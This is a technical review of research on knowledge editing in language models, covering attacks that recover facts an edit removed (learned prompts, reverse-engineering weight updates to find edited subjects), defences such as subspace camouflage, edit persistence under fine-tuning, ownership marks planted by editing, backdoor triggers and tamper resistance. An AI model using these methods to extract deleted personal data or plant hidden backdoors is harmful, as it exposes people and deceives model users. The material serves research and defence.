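Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. The text they tried was either a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question asking whether the old answer is correct.

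The table shows the percentage of CounterFact test cases in which Llama 3 returned to the old answer. Each of these methods had an efficacy of at least 98% on the plain prompts.

| Method | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 31 | 29 |
| MEND | 35 | 34 | 34 |
| ROME | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| AlphaEdit | 73 | 68 | 35 |

The larger Qwen model was no safer. After MEMIT edits, it returned to the old answer in 66% to 79% of cases.

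These percentages describe facts already known to be vulnerable, so they don't estimate how often an edit chosen at random would fail. Xie and colleagues first applied ROME, MEMIT and MEND to a larger set of facts, then kept the cases in which the added text had brought back the old answer after at least one of the three methods.

The added text also contains or describes the old answer, so an adversary must already know the secret to extract it this way. A model might repeat a name from the added text without having any stored information about it. Putting a wrong answer in the same position would show how much of the effect comes from repetition, but the experiments used only the old answer.

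Superficial editing is therefore weak evidence about whether deleted secrets can be recovered, but better evidence about whether corrections can be undone. For example, a model edited to name a new president may go back to naming the former one when a user asks whether the former president is still in office. The same weakness helps someone who suspects a planted falsehood, because mentioning the true answer may be enough to make the model give it again.

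To find the cause, Xie and colleagues compared hidden states with and without the added text. In the early layers, the text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token but did little to strengthen the old one there. The old answer appeared later, when certain attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention component) added it to the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Switching off those heads in a ROME-edited Llama 3 lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. The old answer was still more probable, so these heads are only part of the cause.

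This fits how ROME and MEMIT work, since they rewrite feed-forward matrices and don't change attention weights. But attention heads also copy words from the prompt, and the old answer was either in the prompt or closely related to it, so the experiment can't distinguish a head that retrieves a stored fact from one that copies.

### Prompts that work on many edits

An adversary who doesn't know the answer needs a prompt that works on facts in general. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) introduces MEMENTO, a method that learns such a prompt. It puts 16 trainable vectors in front of the question and adjusts them by gradient descent, with the edited model's weights fixed. The training makes the original answer likely and ranks it above the planted one. It also discourages changes to unrelated text and pulls the model's predictions towards those of the unedited model.

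Baser and colleagues trained the vectors on 1,000 edited facts and tested them on 1,000 others, so the vectors couldn't simply store the answers. They used three models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B-Instruct) and five editing methods (MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE, RECT and CoME). With the vectors, the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's for an average of 80.07% of the test facts. Holmov and colleagues' mask, which changes the weights, averaged about 73% on the same tests.

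The vectors also worked on edits made with a method not used in training, with average recovery between 74% and 83%. An adversary may therefore not need to know which editing method the owner used.

Most users can type only text, not vectors, so a second version of MEMENTO searches for 16 ordinary tokens that have a similar effect. These recovered an average of 49.0% (range 43% to 56%). Anyone can paste the text in front of a question once it has been found, but finding it requires gradients from the edited model and a set of facts with known original and planted answers. The search took between 1.4 and 6.3 hours on one powerful graphics card. Baser and colleagues present the text version as suitable for auditing models behind an ordinary interface, but they didn't test whether text found on one model works on another whose weights are unavailable.

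*The Tokens Remember*, by four of the same researchers, avoids the training. It searches over unusual ways of splitting a question into tokens until the old answer returns. This takes several attempts for every fact, whereas a learned prompt adds almost no time to a query.

In the MEMENTO results, "recovery" means matching the unedited model's top prediction, which may be wrong. In a separate test of recall, unedited GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 21.7% of factual prompts. Many of the predictions the prompt restored were therefore probably not facts stored in the model.

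The learned vectors also improved unedited models. Across the three models, a language model judge rated 35.8% of answers correct without the vectors and 55.1% with them. On a stricter measure, which required the continuation to begin with the standard form of the answer, the score rose from 21.1% to 50.9%. The larger rise on the stricter measure suggests that the vectors partly teach a model to state an answer directly. This more general effect may explain some of the apparent reversal of edits.

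Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer does not show that the old knowledge is still intact in any particular internal representation. The model might rebuild the answer from related facts, for example by inferring a footballer's position from facts about his team. This distinction hardly matters to an owner trying to keep a secret, since the information is exposed either way, but it matters more to researchers who want to explain what an edit does to the weights.

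Their measurements do show how a prompt can weaken an edit without changing the edited weights. An edit adds ΔWk to a layer's output, where ΔW is the change to the weight matrix and k is the key. Text before the subject alters k. In the two-dimensional example from the opening section, the edit adds 2 to the first output for the subject's key, (1, 1). If a prompt moved that key to (1, 0), the edit would add only 0.4, which is 80% less. The learned vectors reduced the size of MEMIT's contribution by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3.

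This can't be the whole explanation, because the contribution fell by similar amounts for facts that MEMENTO failed to recover. In the later layers, the original answer also gained probability at about the same stage as in an unedited model. Baser and colleagues observed these changes together but don't claim to have shown that one causes another.

### What the update reveals

The attacks described so far all start from a known question. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed that an adversary who has the weights from before and after an edit can often work out the question. This could happen if a company published a model, edited it to remove some personal data and then published the corrected version, because anyone with both copies could subtract one set of weights from the other.

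The ROME update is ΔW = L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where k* is the subject's key and C measures how ordinary text uses each direction in key space. Because C is symmetric, multiplying the update by C on the right cancels the inverse:

ΔWC = L(k*)ᵀ.

Every row of the result is a multiple of the subject's key. In the running example, C was diag(4, 1) and the update was [[0.4, 1.6], [0, 0]], whose nonzero row points in the direction (0.25, 1). Multiplying (0.25, 1) by C gives (1, 1), the key for the Space Needle. The adversary learns the key's direction but not its length, because the row also contains the unknown L.

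The adversary needs a list of possible subjects, because a name can't be read directly from a key. The attack runs each name through the original model and records its key, then ranks the names by how closely their keys line up with the recovered direction. In the example, a perfect match scores 1, the key (1, 0) scores 0.71 and the similar key (0.9, 0.8) scores 0.998. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so unrelated subjects are usually easier to tell apart. The adversary doesn't need the original prompt at this stage, because a subject's key changes little from one prompt to another.

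For a MEMIT batch, the number of nonzero singular values normally equals the number of edited facts. The rows of ΔWC then span the same space as the subjects' keys, and the attack ranks each name by how much of its key lies in that space. The attack needs a small adjustment to account for AlphaEdit's projection.

The second stage looks for the relation, such as place of birth or phone number. An edit usually makes the model very sure of its new answer, so the attack tries each candidate question and measures how far the entropy of the prediction has fallen. The score is

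(H_before − H_after) / H_after,

where H is the entropy. With the subject and relation in hand, the adversary simply asks the original model for the old answer.

Sun and colleagues tested batches of 10, 50 and 100 edits on GPT-J, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with about 2,000 candidate subjects and 1,000 candidate questions. The first stage identified 93% to 100% of the edited subjects. It also identified every subject when ROME edits were made one at a time, but this test covered only five edits for each model and dataset. Comparing only the two models' outputs worked much less well on large batches. For 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3, it found 45% of the CounterFact subjects.

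Expanding the adversary's list of names to 10 million lowered recall by no more than 3%. Against MEMIT, an estimate of C from 100 text samples was enough, so the adversary did not need the owner's exact copy. The adversary was less successful at finding the relation, which reduced the number of old answers recovered. The table shows the percentage recovered after batches of 100 MEMIT edits.

| Model | CounterFact, first guess | CounterFact, 20 guesses | zsRE, first guess | zsRE, 20 guesses |
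|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 35 | 78 | 28 | 62 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 74 | 7 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33 | 81 | 25 | 65 |

In one failure, an edit had changed the place of origin of the band Anaal Nathrakh. The edited model's answers also became more certain on where the band was headquartered and where it was developed, questions that suit a company or a piece of software. Both ranked above the question about the band's origin, which came 17th.

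The old answer comes from the original model, so this attack doesn't show that the edited model still contains it. Someone with the original weights could already ask about any person, but the update reveals which people wanted their data removed, and so whom to ask about. A perfect deletion method would have the same problem if its update revealed the subject.

A defender can use the same calculation. A hub that has the base model and finds an edited copy could identify the subject of a planted claim. Youssef and colleagues' EditScope can recover the new answer from an edited matrix but not the subject, so the two methods complement each other. But the candidate lists must include the right subject and question, which is easier to ensure for famous people than for an obscure chemical or a backdoor's trigger.

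### Hiding the subject among decoys

Sun and colleagues also propose a defence, subspace camouflage, which makes the update point towards a mixture of the real subject and an unrelated one. For a single edit, it replaces the key in the row of the update with

k̃ = k* + α (‖k*‖ / ‖k_d‖) k_d,

where k_d is the decoy's key and α sets the strength of the disguise. The new update is

ΔW = (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k̃)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̃)ᵀk*).

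The division ensures that the real subject's key still produces exactly the value the editor wants.

If the decoy in the two-dimensional example has the key (1, −1) and α is 1, the mixed key is (2, 0) and the update becomes [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. This update still moves the output for (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (3, 1), but an adversary who multiplies it by C now gets the direction (1, 0), which belongs to neither subject.

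Disguising the update does more damage to ordinary text, because ROME's original update was the one that did the least. In the example, the damage rises from 3.2 to 4 × 2² = 16. The decoy's first output also shifts by 2, the full amount intended for the Space Needle. The example's two dimensions exaggerate both effects, but Sun and colleagues found them in real models too. At strengths of 3 and above, Llama 3 increasingly made things up about the decoy subjects.

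They tested the defence on Llama 3 by measuring where the real subjects ranked on the adversary's list. With 100 edits, a perfect attack ranks them 1 to 100, an average of 50.5. After MEMIT edits to CounterFact facts, the average was 50.8 without camouflage. At a camouflage strength of 5, it rose to 394, while efficacy stayed at about 96%. At a strength of 7, MEMIT's average rank reached 634 with 91% efficacy, but AlphaEdit's efficacy fell to 46%.

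An average rank of 394 still narrows the search considerably, since a random ordering of about 2,000 names would give an average of about 1,000. Single edits were easier to find. Even at a strength of 9, the subject of a ROME edit had an average rank of 17 on CounterFact and 30 on zsRE, so an adversary with 20 or 30 guesses could find many of these subjects. On zsRE, a strength of 4 raised the average rank after MEMIT edits only to 176 and lowered efficacy from 91% to 59%.

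Sun and colleagues prove that an adversary can't tell from the singular vectors of the update alone whether the owner used camouflage. The proof doesn't cover adversaries with other information, such as a list of people who have asked for their data to be deleted. Camouflage also doesn't remove anything from the original model, which still gives the old answer to anyone who asks about the right person.

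## Can an edit be made to last?

A model's owner who corrects a fact wants the correction to survive later training, a property called persistence. A company that hides an ownership mark in its model wants the mark to survive a thief's attempts to remove it. The publisher of an open model may want to prevent other people from usefully editing it. These aims are increasingly difficult because ordinary training doesn't target the edit, a thief can choose how to attack the mark, and a publisher has to anticipate edits that nobody has made yet.

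### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

Companies often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own text, which usually has nothing to do with any edited fact. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether edits survive such training. They edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL using ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of a single layer, and MALMEN, a learned editor of the same family as MEND. They then trained the edited models on web pages, other facts, film reviews to classify, or instructions with answers. To avoid teaching or contradicting the edited facts, they removed training texts that shared content words with the prompts or true answers.

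For comparison, they tracked 100 facts that the model had learned in its original training. Editing alone removed about a fifth of these, and fine-tuning removed hardly any more. The edited facts generally didn't last as well, although MALMEN's edits lasted about as well as the original facts in three of the four kinds of training. ROME's edits faded most when the model was trained on web text, reviews and instructions, but lasted best when the training text was in the same format as the edits.

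One ROME edit attributed Windows Mobile 6.5 to Apple with a probability of 99.2%. This fell to 29.7% before the model was halfway through its first pass over the web text, and to 4.9% early in the second. The model came to favour Intel, at about 25%, instead of returning to Microsoft, the original answer. The ordinary facts started at around 60% and were much more stable, so an edit's high initial probability is a poor sign of how long it will last.

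Wen and Zhang suggest that ordinary facts last because the model learned them from many phrasings and stores them across many layers, while an edit uses one phrasing and usually changes one layer. They tested only the part about layers. In one experiment, they edited layer 1 and then trained only the layers after 10, 20, 30 or 40. More edits survived the later the trained layers began, and when only the layers after 40 were trained, the edits lasted as well as ordinary facts. They also edited layer 10 and trained five neighbouring layers at a time. The fewest edits survived when those five layers were centred on the edited one. Each model trained to the same validation result, so the edits didn't survive merely because freezing layers made the model learn less.

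Whether an edit lasts depends partly on which layers are trained afterwards. The edited layer produces the planted value v* as long as W'k* = v*. Training that layer changes W', and training earlier layers changes k*, so either can break the equality. Training only later layers preserves it and can only change how the model uses v*.

Freezing layers helps an owner who also does the fine-tuning, though it slows training and limits what the model can learn. An attacker who plants an edit can't make the people who download the model freeze the right layers.

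### Why the losses vary so much

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, ran a much larger comparison of 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and kind of training. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 zsRE edits that worked, before and after training on common-sense questions.

| Method and model | Before training | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
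|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| MEMIT, Llama-2-7B | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-2-7B | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Averaged over these models and three batch sizes, full fine-tuning lowered the edits' success rate by 38% of its earlier value, compared with about 29% for LoRA. Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning removes markedly more edits, but the difference comes from Llama-2, where it lowered success by 74%. On GPT-J it lowered success by only 4.5%, far less than LoRA did, and on GPT-2 XL it also removed fewer edits than LoRA on average. Someone trying to remove edits from a suspect model therefore can't assume that full fine-tuning will work better than LoRA.

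AlphaEdit's edits usually faded more than MEMIT's after fine-tuning, and the difference was especially large on GPT-2 XL. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to that model, full fine-tuning cut AlphaEdit's success from 100% to 21.9%, about the score of an unedited GPT-2 XL, while MEMIT's success fell only from 93.4% to 92.6%. On Llama-2 fine-tuned with LoRA, AlphaEdit lost more edits than MEMIT but had started so far ahead that slightly more of its edits still worked afterwards.

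AlphaEdit confines its updates to directions that ordinary text hardly uses. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite those directions freely because changes there don't affect the training loss. They didn't test this explanation, and there is a reason to doubt it. Each token's gradient is the error signal times the layer's input, so plain gradient descent changes the layer's weight matrix only along input directions that occur in the training text.

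In the two-dimensional example, AlphaEdit's update was [[0, 2], [0, 0]]. Training on text whose keys all lie along (1, 0) would change only the first column of the matrix, so it would leave the edit, which is in the second, intact. This holds only roughly for real optimisers, because many rescale the step for each weight separately.

A shift in the subject's key could explain the loss instead. If training the earlier layers moved the Space Needle's key from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5), AlphaEdit's update would add 1 to the first output, half the intended 2. ROME's update would add 1.2, because it relies partly on the common direction. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved hidden states much further than editing had, and across more layers. That fits this explanation, but they didn't intervene to test whether the movement caused the loss.

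Their results on freezing layers seem to contradict those of Wen and Zhang. The table shows the success of AlphaEdit's CounterFact edits on Llama-2, in per cent.

| Layers trained | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| All | 98.0 | 90.6 |
| Only edited layers | 66.0 | 57.8 |
| Only unedited layers | 72.0 | 60.3 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that training either group of layers alone removes more edits than training all layers, possibly because each layer has to change more when fewer are trained. However, the row for all layers looks wrong. Its figures, 98% and 90.6%, exactly match the paper's results for GPT-2 XL, so they may come from the wrong model. Elsewhere in the paper, every kind of fine-tuning on Llama-2 reduced these edits to at most 66% and 57%. If those Llama-2 figures are the right comparison, leaving the edited layers untouched preserved slightly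 more edits than training all layers.

The remaining difference between the studies is plausibly because this experiment trains unedited layers, including those before the edit, which changes the subject's key. In the experiment where Wen and Zhang preserved nearly all the edits, they trained only layers long after the edited one.

Both studies found that when an edit is lost, the model often gives an answer that is neither the original nor the edited one. One edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model said London. Fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable way to restore the correct answer, even when it removes a false edit. Cheng and colleagues also noticed from reading examples that edits with common answers, such as "English" or "piano", tended to survive, while those with rare answers, such as "Lecanorales", tended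 to disappear. They didn't test whether word frequency was the cause.

### Keys that hold under other wordings

A user can get around an edit by rewording the prompt, without changing the weights. An edit that puts Slovenia in Antarctica may fail when the question uses "Republic of Slovenia", because the longer name produces a different key. According to *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a locate-and-edit method can avoid this only if every wording of the subject overlaps enough with the edited key and no unrelated text overlaps with it too much.

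Making an edit stronger can't both extend it to rewordings and keep it from affecting unrelated subjects if the keys are badly placed. Suppose a rewording has an overlap of 0.4 with the edited key, so it receives 40% of the intended change. An edit 2.5 times as strong would give that rewording the full change, but it would also increase the change to an unrelated subject with an overlap of 0.2 from 20% to 50% of the intended amount.

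Yan and colleagues measured the overlaps in Llama-2 and found that real keys often violate both conditions. Rephrasing a subject or shuffling its tokens usually lowered the overlap from 1 to below 0.4, and putting 512 tokens of unrelated text in front produced overlaps between 0.2 and 0.9. But a passage about basketball ending in "Kobe" had a key very close to the one for Michael Jordan.

Their remedy, called REP, adds a small trained module that corrects the key before it reaches the edited matrix:

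k̂ = k + g(k) p(k).

The function p computes a correction, and the gate g controls whether it is applied to each token. Training pulls the keys of different wordings towards the edited key and penalises moving the edited key itself.

On Llama-2-7B, REP raised ROME's success on rephrased subjects from 61.0% to 88.0% for wordings used to train the module, and from 62.6% to 75.5% for new ones. Specificity fell by 1.5 points. The largest gain in the paper, 66.4 points, was for EMMET edits on shuffled subject names used in training. On shuffles not used in training, success rose from 16.5% to 42.5%, so the 66.4-point gain overstates how well the correction works on new shuffles.

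REP might also help an edit withstand prompts designed to bring back the old answer, since the learned prompts in MEMENTO weakened edits partly by changing the keys. But Yan and colleagues tested REP with ordinary rewordings and irrelevant text, not prompts optimised to defeat the edit. They also tested one edit at a time, without later fine-tuning. Because the module is separate from the edited matrix, someone with the weights could delete it.

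### Edits as ownership marks

A company that publishes weights under a restrictive licence may want to recognise its model inside someone else's product. It can plant an unusual question and answer in the model before release, then ask the suspect product that question. This doesn't require access to the product's weights, but the planted answer has to survive any changes the other company made to the model.

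*FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used AlphaEdit to plant ten such pairs, including the trigger "MODEL OWNER" with the answer "MICROSOFT". Earlier marks often used gibberish, which a filter can spot because a language model assigns it very low probability. FPEdit's triggers had an average perplexity of 43, in the range of ordinary requests, compared with 1,813 for those of an earlier method, IF. FPEdit also calculates each trigger's key without the random passages that ROME puts in front, because the mark only has to work on the exact trigger and a narrower key makes accidental activation less likely. None of 1,000 ordinary requests set off the marks.

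The researchers tried several treatments on the marked models. Pruning sets small weights to zero, and merging combines the weights of two models, here the marked Llama-2-7B and the unmarked chat version. The table shows how often the triggers still produced the planted answers, as a percentage. The merging figures are for one model, and the others are averages over four. The last column gives the results when the same pairs were planted by ordinary fine-tuning.

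| Treatment | FPEdit | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 72.8 |
| Full fine-tuning on new data | 98.3 | 78.0 |
| LoRA on new data | 99.6 | 74.3 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 99.5 | 73.0 |
| Pruning 20% of weights | 90.0 | 71.0 |
| Merging, 80% marked | 99.0 | 51.0 |
| Merging, 70% marked | 58.0 | 49.0 |

Marks made by ordinary fine-tuning worked less well from the start, but on average later training left them about as reliable as before. This doesn't support Wang and colleagues' argument that such marks are fragile, at least under later training. Durability may therefore depend more on the choice of trigger than on the editing method, as with BadEdit, whose rare triggers also survived further training.

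FPEdit's edits survived fine-tuning almost perfectly, while Cheng and colleagues found large losses for AlphaEdit. This may be because FPEdit made ten edits instead of at least 100, used triggers that seldom occur in training text, and didn't have to override a well-known fact. The fine-tuning recipes may also have differed. Neither study separates the effects of these factors.

Merging damaged the marks most. If the merge is a weighted average, keeping 70% of the marked model multiplies the edit by roughly 0.7, and the model stops giving the planted answer once the edit is too weak. An owner who tried all ten triggers would still expect about six planted answers, which is good evidence of copying because an unmarked model is unlikely to give any. To avoid detection, a thief would have to weaken the marks further, and would need a closely related, unmarked model to merge with.

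A thief might apply these treatments without knowing about the mark. They don't include the methods for removing edits described earlier, such as deleting a matrix's largest components or training a mask. The results are therefore better evidence that the mark survives ordinary handling than that it survives a determined search.

A different kind of mark avoids strange answers altogether. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EditMark*, use mathematical questions with many correct answers. Asked for two solutions of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, a model may answer "1, 2" or "2, 3", and the owner can assign a different code to each. If a question has n solutions and the model must list m of them in order, it can carry

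⌊log₂(n! / (n − m)!)⌋ bits.

If a question has three solutions and asks for two, there are six possible answers, counting order, which is enough to carry two bits. A question that has 100 solutions and asks for five could carry 33 bits, more than enough to give every customer's copy of a model its own number. The owner could then tell which customer had leaked a copy.

EditMark plants a mark in a model by repeating an AlphaEdit-style update until the remaining error is small. It adds random noise during editing to make the mark more robust, and varies the form of the questions because edits to similar questions interfere with each other. The paper reports planting a 32-bit mark in under 20 seconds, compared with 6,875 seconds for fine-tuning, and reading it back every time from the marked model. It assumes a thief who knows the model is marked and can fine-tune, prune or round the weights,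 but its abstract claims only "a certain degree of robustness" against such attacks.

Ownership marks and backdoors must both go unnoticed by ordinary users and still make a chosen input produce a chosen output after other people have changed the model. EditMark's comparison of watermarking methods includes BadEdit, which Li, Li and colleagues designed as an attack. A technique that makes FPEdit's marks harder to remove would probably also help someone planting a hidden command.

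### Training a model to resist changes

Tamper resistance is meant to make unwanted changes to a model difficult before anyone attempts them. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, an early and influential method, in 2024. It was designed for publishers of open models who had removed dangerous knowledge or trained the models to refuse harmful requests, and who feared that others would undo this by fine-tuning.

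TAR rehearses the attack during training. It takes the current weights θ, runs a simulated attack on a copy, and measures how far the attack succeeded. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well next time, while preserving ordinary abilities. In outline, it minimises

ability loss(θ) + λ × attack success(A(θ)),

where A(θ) are the weights after the simulated attack and λ sets the balance between the two goals. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that the safeguards held through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

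Later in 2024, Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and a related defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed or training setup, could defeat safeguards that had seemed durable. The rehearsed attacks had covered too little of what an attacker could do.

Removing dangerous text before the original training gave more durable results. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text on dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, though they could still use the information when it was in the prompt. Filtering helps prevent recovery because the model has little knowledge to recover. It wouldn't stop someone from planting a new falsehood or a backdoor, because the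 attacker supplies that content.

Resistance to fine-tuning also doesn't imply resistance to a locate-and-edit method. Whatever the value of W, ROME can find a matrix that turns k* into v*, provided the key isn't zero and C is invertible. A defence would have to make the attacker's answer unreachable from any value the layer could return, or make such an edit damage too much else. Holmov and colleagues' mask wouldn't serve as such a defence, because an attacker can remove it. The models edited in the 2026 studies of backdoors and reversal had no special protection, so those studies don't show how well a defence like TAR would work against editing.

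### Models that only a key holder can edit

Youssef and colleagues propose conditionally editable models, in which an edit made without a private key would damage the model's general abilities. The publisher could keep the key or share it with trusted developers, so the people who maintain the model could still edit it. Youssef and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to achieve, and they describe no method or experiment.

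A simple attempt shows part of the difficulty. Suppose a publisher scrambles a layer by replacing each key k with Mk, where M is a secret invertible matrix, and replacing W with WM⁻¹. The layer still returns the same outputs, because WM⁻¹Mk = Wk. An attacker who doesn't know M can measure the scrambled keys directly, and their covariance is MCMᵀ. The overlap that determines an edit's effect on another key is then

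(Mk*)ᵀ(MCMᵀ)⁻¹(Mk) = (k*)ᵀC⁻¹k,

the same as before. A ROME edit therefore works exactly as well on the scrambled layer, with the same side effects. A useful private key would have to do more than hide the layer's coordinates, since anyone who can run the model can measure the vectors an edit needs.

Other researchers are training networks to be easier to edit. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) introduced Edit-Ready Training for image classifiers. Like TAR, it tries out changes to the network during training, but it rewards the network when the edit succeeds.

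Each rehearsal moves a concept, such as one species of bird, from its current class to another. The method uses a few pictures to find a direction d that separates the concept from other images. It adds a multiple of d to the target class's row in the final matrix and subtracts the same multiple from the old class's row. It then tests the edited network on new pictures of the concept and on pictures whose labels shouldn't change. Finally, it uses the errors to adjust the original network and discards the temporary edit.

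Language models then edited the finished networks with limited access and no gradients. On a task that required correcting a confusion between two classes, Edit-Ready Training raised the net score, which accounts for both success and side effects, from 0.46 to 0.79 for GPT-6 Astra and from 0.44 to 0.74 for Claude Opus 5.5. In four of the nine settings, standard networks were already easy to edit, and the special training added little on average. Most comparisons used only one network for each training method.

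These results show that training can affect how easily someone edits an image classifier, but not that the opposite training would make a language model hard to edit. Unlike the private-key proposal, Edit-Ready Training doesn't distinguish between editors, so a network that is easier for its owner to correct may also be easier for an attacker to alter.

### Anyone with an earlier copy can restore it

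Anyone with write access and a copy of the weights from before the edit can undo even a durable edit by restoring the old weights. No training method prevents this, because restoring a file doesn't depend on how the edited network responds to training. Resistance to retraining can make an edit harder to undo only for people who lack such a copy.

Editing a model after its release doesn't change the copies people have already saved. If a company releases a model, finds that it reveals a phone number, and publishes an edited version, anyone who saved the first release still has the number. Similarly, if the company adds an ownership mark in the second release, a thief can use the unmarked first release. Owners who rely on a mark or a tamper-resistant safeguard should therefore add it before the weights leave their control.

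For a planted falsehood, the limit helps the defender. A hub that has the genuine base model can restore it without finding the trigger or working out what the edit does. People who have only the altered copy cannot do this, and they are the ones who most need the edit to be removable. Restoring the hub's version also does not fix copies that users have already downloaded.

Even where no earlier copy exists, protecting a model can't make misuse harder than the attacker's easiest alternative, which may be to edit another open model of similar ability. A publisher can make its own weights hard to alter but has no control over other publishers' models.
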